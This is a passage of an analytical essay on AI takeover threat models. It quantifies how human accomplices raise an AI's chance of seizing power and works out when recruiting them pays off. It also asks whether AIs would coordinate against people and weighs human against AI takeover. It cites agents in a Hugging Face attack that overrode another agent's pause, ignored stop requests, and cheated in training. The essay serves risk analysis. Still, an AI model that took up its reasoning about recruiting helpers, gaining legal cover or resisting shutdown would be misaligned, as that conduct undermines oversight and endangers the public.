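to the chance of a takeover. If a is 10%, h is 50% and s is 20%, help adds 9 percentage points and the total chance is 19%. If the AI has a 60% chance alone, the same help adds only 4 points, for a total of 64%. All of these percentages are invented to show how the parts fit together.

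By this measure, help matters less as AI gets better. But in both cases help cuts the chance that nothing happens by a tenth, from 90% to 81% in the first and from 40% to 36% in the second. Keeping people from helping therefore remains as valuable as before, in proportion to the chance that is left.

Help might also become more effective as the AI improves, because a better planner can do more with the same server or corrupt official. The table compares help that is enough 20% of the time, however capable the AI is, with help that becomes more effective. The chance of finding help stays at 50% throughout.

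| Chance of success alone | Added by help that is enough 20% of the time | Chance that improving help is enough | Added by improving help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 points | 20% | 9 points |
| 30% | 7 points | 40% | 14 points |
| 60% | 4 points | 60% | 12 points |
| 90% | 1 point | 80% | 4 points |

In the last column, the added risk rises and then falls. Help adds the most risk when the AI is capable enough to use it well but still needs it. If the AI has a 60% chance of succeeding alone, help adds more than the original 9 points when it is sufficient more than 45% of the time. A very capable AI needs help so rarely that even excellent help adds little risk.

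An AI that is better at persuasion would also find help more often. If h rose from 50% to 90% in the 60% row of the table, improving help would add about 22 points instead of 12.

### When asking for help is a mistake

The formula assumes that an AI loses nothing by looking for help. In the first section's example, though, it had only a 1 in 11 chance of finding a helper before someone reported it. Suppose the first report ends the attempt. The AI then does better to ask than to act alone only if

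chance of success with help > 11 × chance of success alone

An AI with a 5% chance of succeeding alone would need help that raised its chance above 55%. If its chance alone is better than about 9%, it should never ask for help, since even help that guaranteed success wouldn't be worth the risk. With these numbers, only weak AIs would recruit accomplices. The calculation doesn't apply to people who don't know they are helping an AI.

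Helpers can also cause trouble later. If a helper has a 3% chance each month of confessing, quitting or getting caught, there is a 48% chance that he lasts two years. For three such helpers, the chance that all of them last that long is 11%. A helper who has the servers registered in his name could sell them, switch them off or threaten to do so unless the AI pays him more. The AI couldn't take him to court without revealing itself. An AI that can find its own computers and control its own robots has good reason to avoid these risks by working without helpers.

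However, human help is a concern even if strong AIs don't want it. An AI with help needs less skill, and developers build weak systems before strong ones, so an attempt with help can happen sooner, when defences are worse and researchers know less about controlling AI. A helper also gives an AI legal cover. Police can seize a hacked computer as soon as its owner complains, but nobody has a reason to complain about a computer that a paying customer has rented in his own name.

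Human help may matter most when someone tries to shut the AI down. Karnofsky compares an established AI headquarters to a small country that others hesitate to attack, partly because the danger would remain ambiguous. An AI with employees, customers and investors could have similar protection without any weapons, because voters would lose jobs or savings if it were shut down. GPT-4o's admirers had much less than that to lose, and they kept it available for about six more months by complaining. A government might spend years in court trying to close a business that half a city depends on, far longer than the minutes a developer needs to switch off a secret program.

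The two sides of this argument are mostly thinking of different kinds of helpers. Secret accomplices are risky for an AI and become less useful as it improves. People who openly depend on it have no secret to leak and may defend it without being asked. Open dependence is the larger danger, and Kulveit and colleagues expect more people to become dependent even if no AI encourages it.

### Would AIs side with each other or with people?

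Many companies and governments will have powerful AIs, and some of these systems might defend people against the others. Karnofsky thinks this would provide little protection if AIs in general had goals that conflict with ours and were willing to coordinate. It therefore matters whether AIs would prefer each other to a human ally, and researchers disagree about this.

AIs have some obvious reasons to cooperate with each other. Carlsmith notes that copies of one system may coordinate and share information far better than human groups do. Systems from different companies could probably find ways to communicate too. People may also be unwilling to offer an AI much, or unable to tell which of two AIs is lying when each accuses the other. And AIs that don't trust each other's promises could try to ensure that each keeps some power after a takeover.

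People can offer an AI a contract that a court will enforce, which fellow conspirators can't. The partners of an AI that lies to humans and breaks the law to seize power also have good reason to expect the same treatment. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. A single informer can also expose a conspiracy. If ten groups of AIs each have an independent 10% chance of warning people, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. If all ten are copies that decide alike, the chance is only 10%. This is a strong reason not to run every important institution on the same model.

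Whether an AI would side with people or join a takeover depends largely on how greedy it is. Suppose five groups of AIs together have a 50% chance of taking over and would share the world equally. On average, each group can expect 10% of the world. An AI that always wants more would side with people only if they offered a larger share than that, which they would almost certainly refuse to do. An AI that wants just enough to finish a project of its own would do better to accept a small, safe payment than to risk everything on a takeover. A few rich people could afford such a payment without anyone else's agreement, but they couldn't promise the AI lasting legal rights.

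The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some evidence for cooperation between AIs. They divided up the work, and some put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. When one agent recognised that its next step might be unauthorised and paused, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. But the agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Most of them ran on one model and had to pass the same kind of exercise, so the case is little evidence of whether rivals with different goals would stay loyal to each other.

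Besides siding with other AIs or with humanity as a whole, an AI could side with a few people against everyone else, such as a general or the head of an AI company who is planning a coup. Such an ally may have soldiers, servers and official authority, and has strong reasons to keep quiet. But because the AI and its ally would both be breaking the law, neither could rely on the courts if the other cheated. A government could also give the AI weapons or legal protection that private helpers can't.

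### Would a human takeover be worse?

If such an alliance succeeded, either the human or the AI could end up in charge. Davidson (2025) compares the two outcomes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, and tentatively leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

He first observes that current AIs are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness they could get away with, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behavior and can watch them far more closely. But the comparison has to be between an AI and a human that would actually seize power. An AI that did so would show that much of its training had failed. A human who did so would probably be unusually ruthless, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI.

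This selection can make the AIs that seize power worse rulers than the humans who do, even if AIs would rule better on average. Suppose we score how well each would rule. AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, because nobody knows what future systems will value, and humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores are normally distributed and only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the AIs that do so average about 14 and the humans about 26.

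Davidson reasonably replies that a willingness to seize power may have little to do with bad goals. It may depend mainly on whether someone respects laws and other people's rights, and an AI could fail at that while still wanting people to be happy. If the two traits were unrelated, the averages would stay at 60 and 50, and the AI would be the better ruler. The answer therefore depends on how closely an AI's respect for rules is tied to its other values, which nobody has yet measured in a system capable of taking over.

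Davidson also admits that future training may consist mostly of rewarding AIs automatically for completing tasks, which could make them driven and productive rather than kind. The Hugging Face case makes this more worrying than when he wrote. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some models for cheating, and it worked out much of what had happened only afterwards, even though it had records of the agents' reasoning. Davidson's claim that developers can reward only good behavior now looks too optimistic.

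Another reason to fear AI takeover more than human takeover is that an AI can copy itself and never has to retire, whereas dictators die and their successors sometimes undo what they did. Advanced technology might remove this difference by letting human rulers live much longer. Even if Davidson is right, his argument is not a good reason to help an AI seize power while there is still a fair chance of preventing both kinds of takeover. But it could tempt someone who believes that a human dictator is about to win and that only an AI can stop him. A manipulative AI would have a strong reason to encourage that belief.
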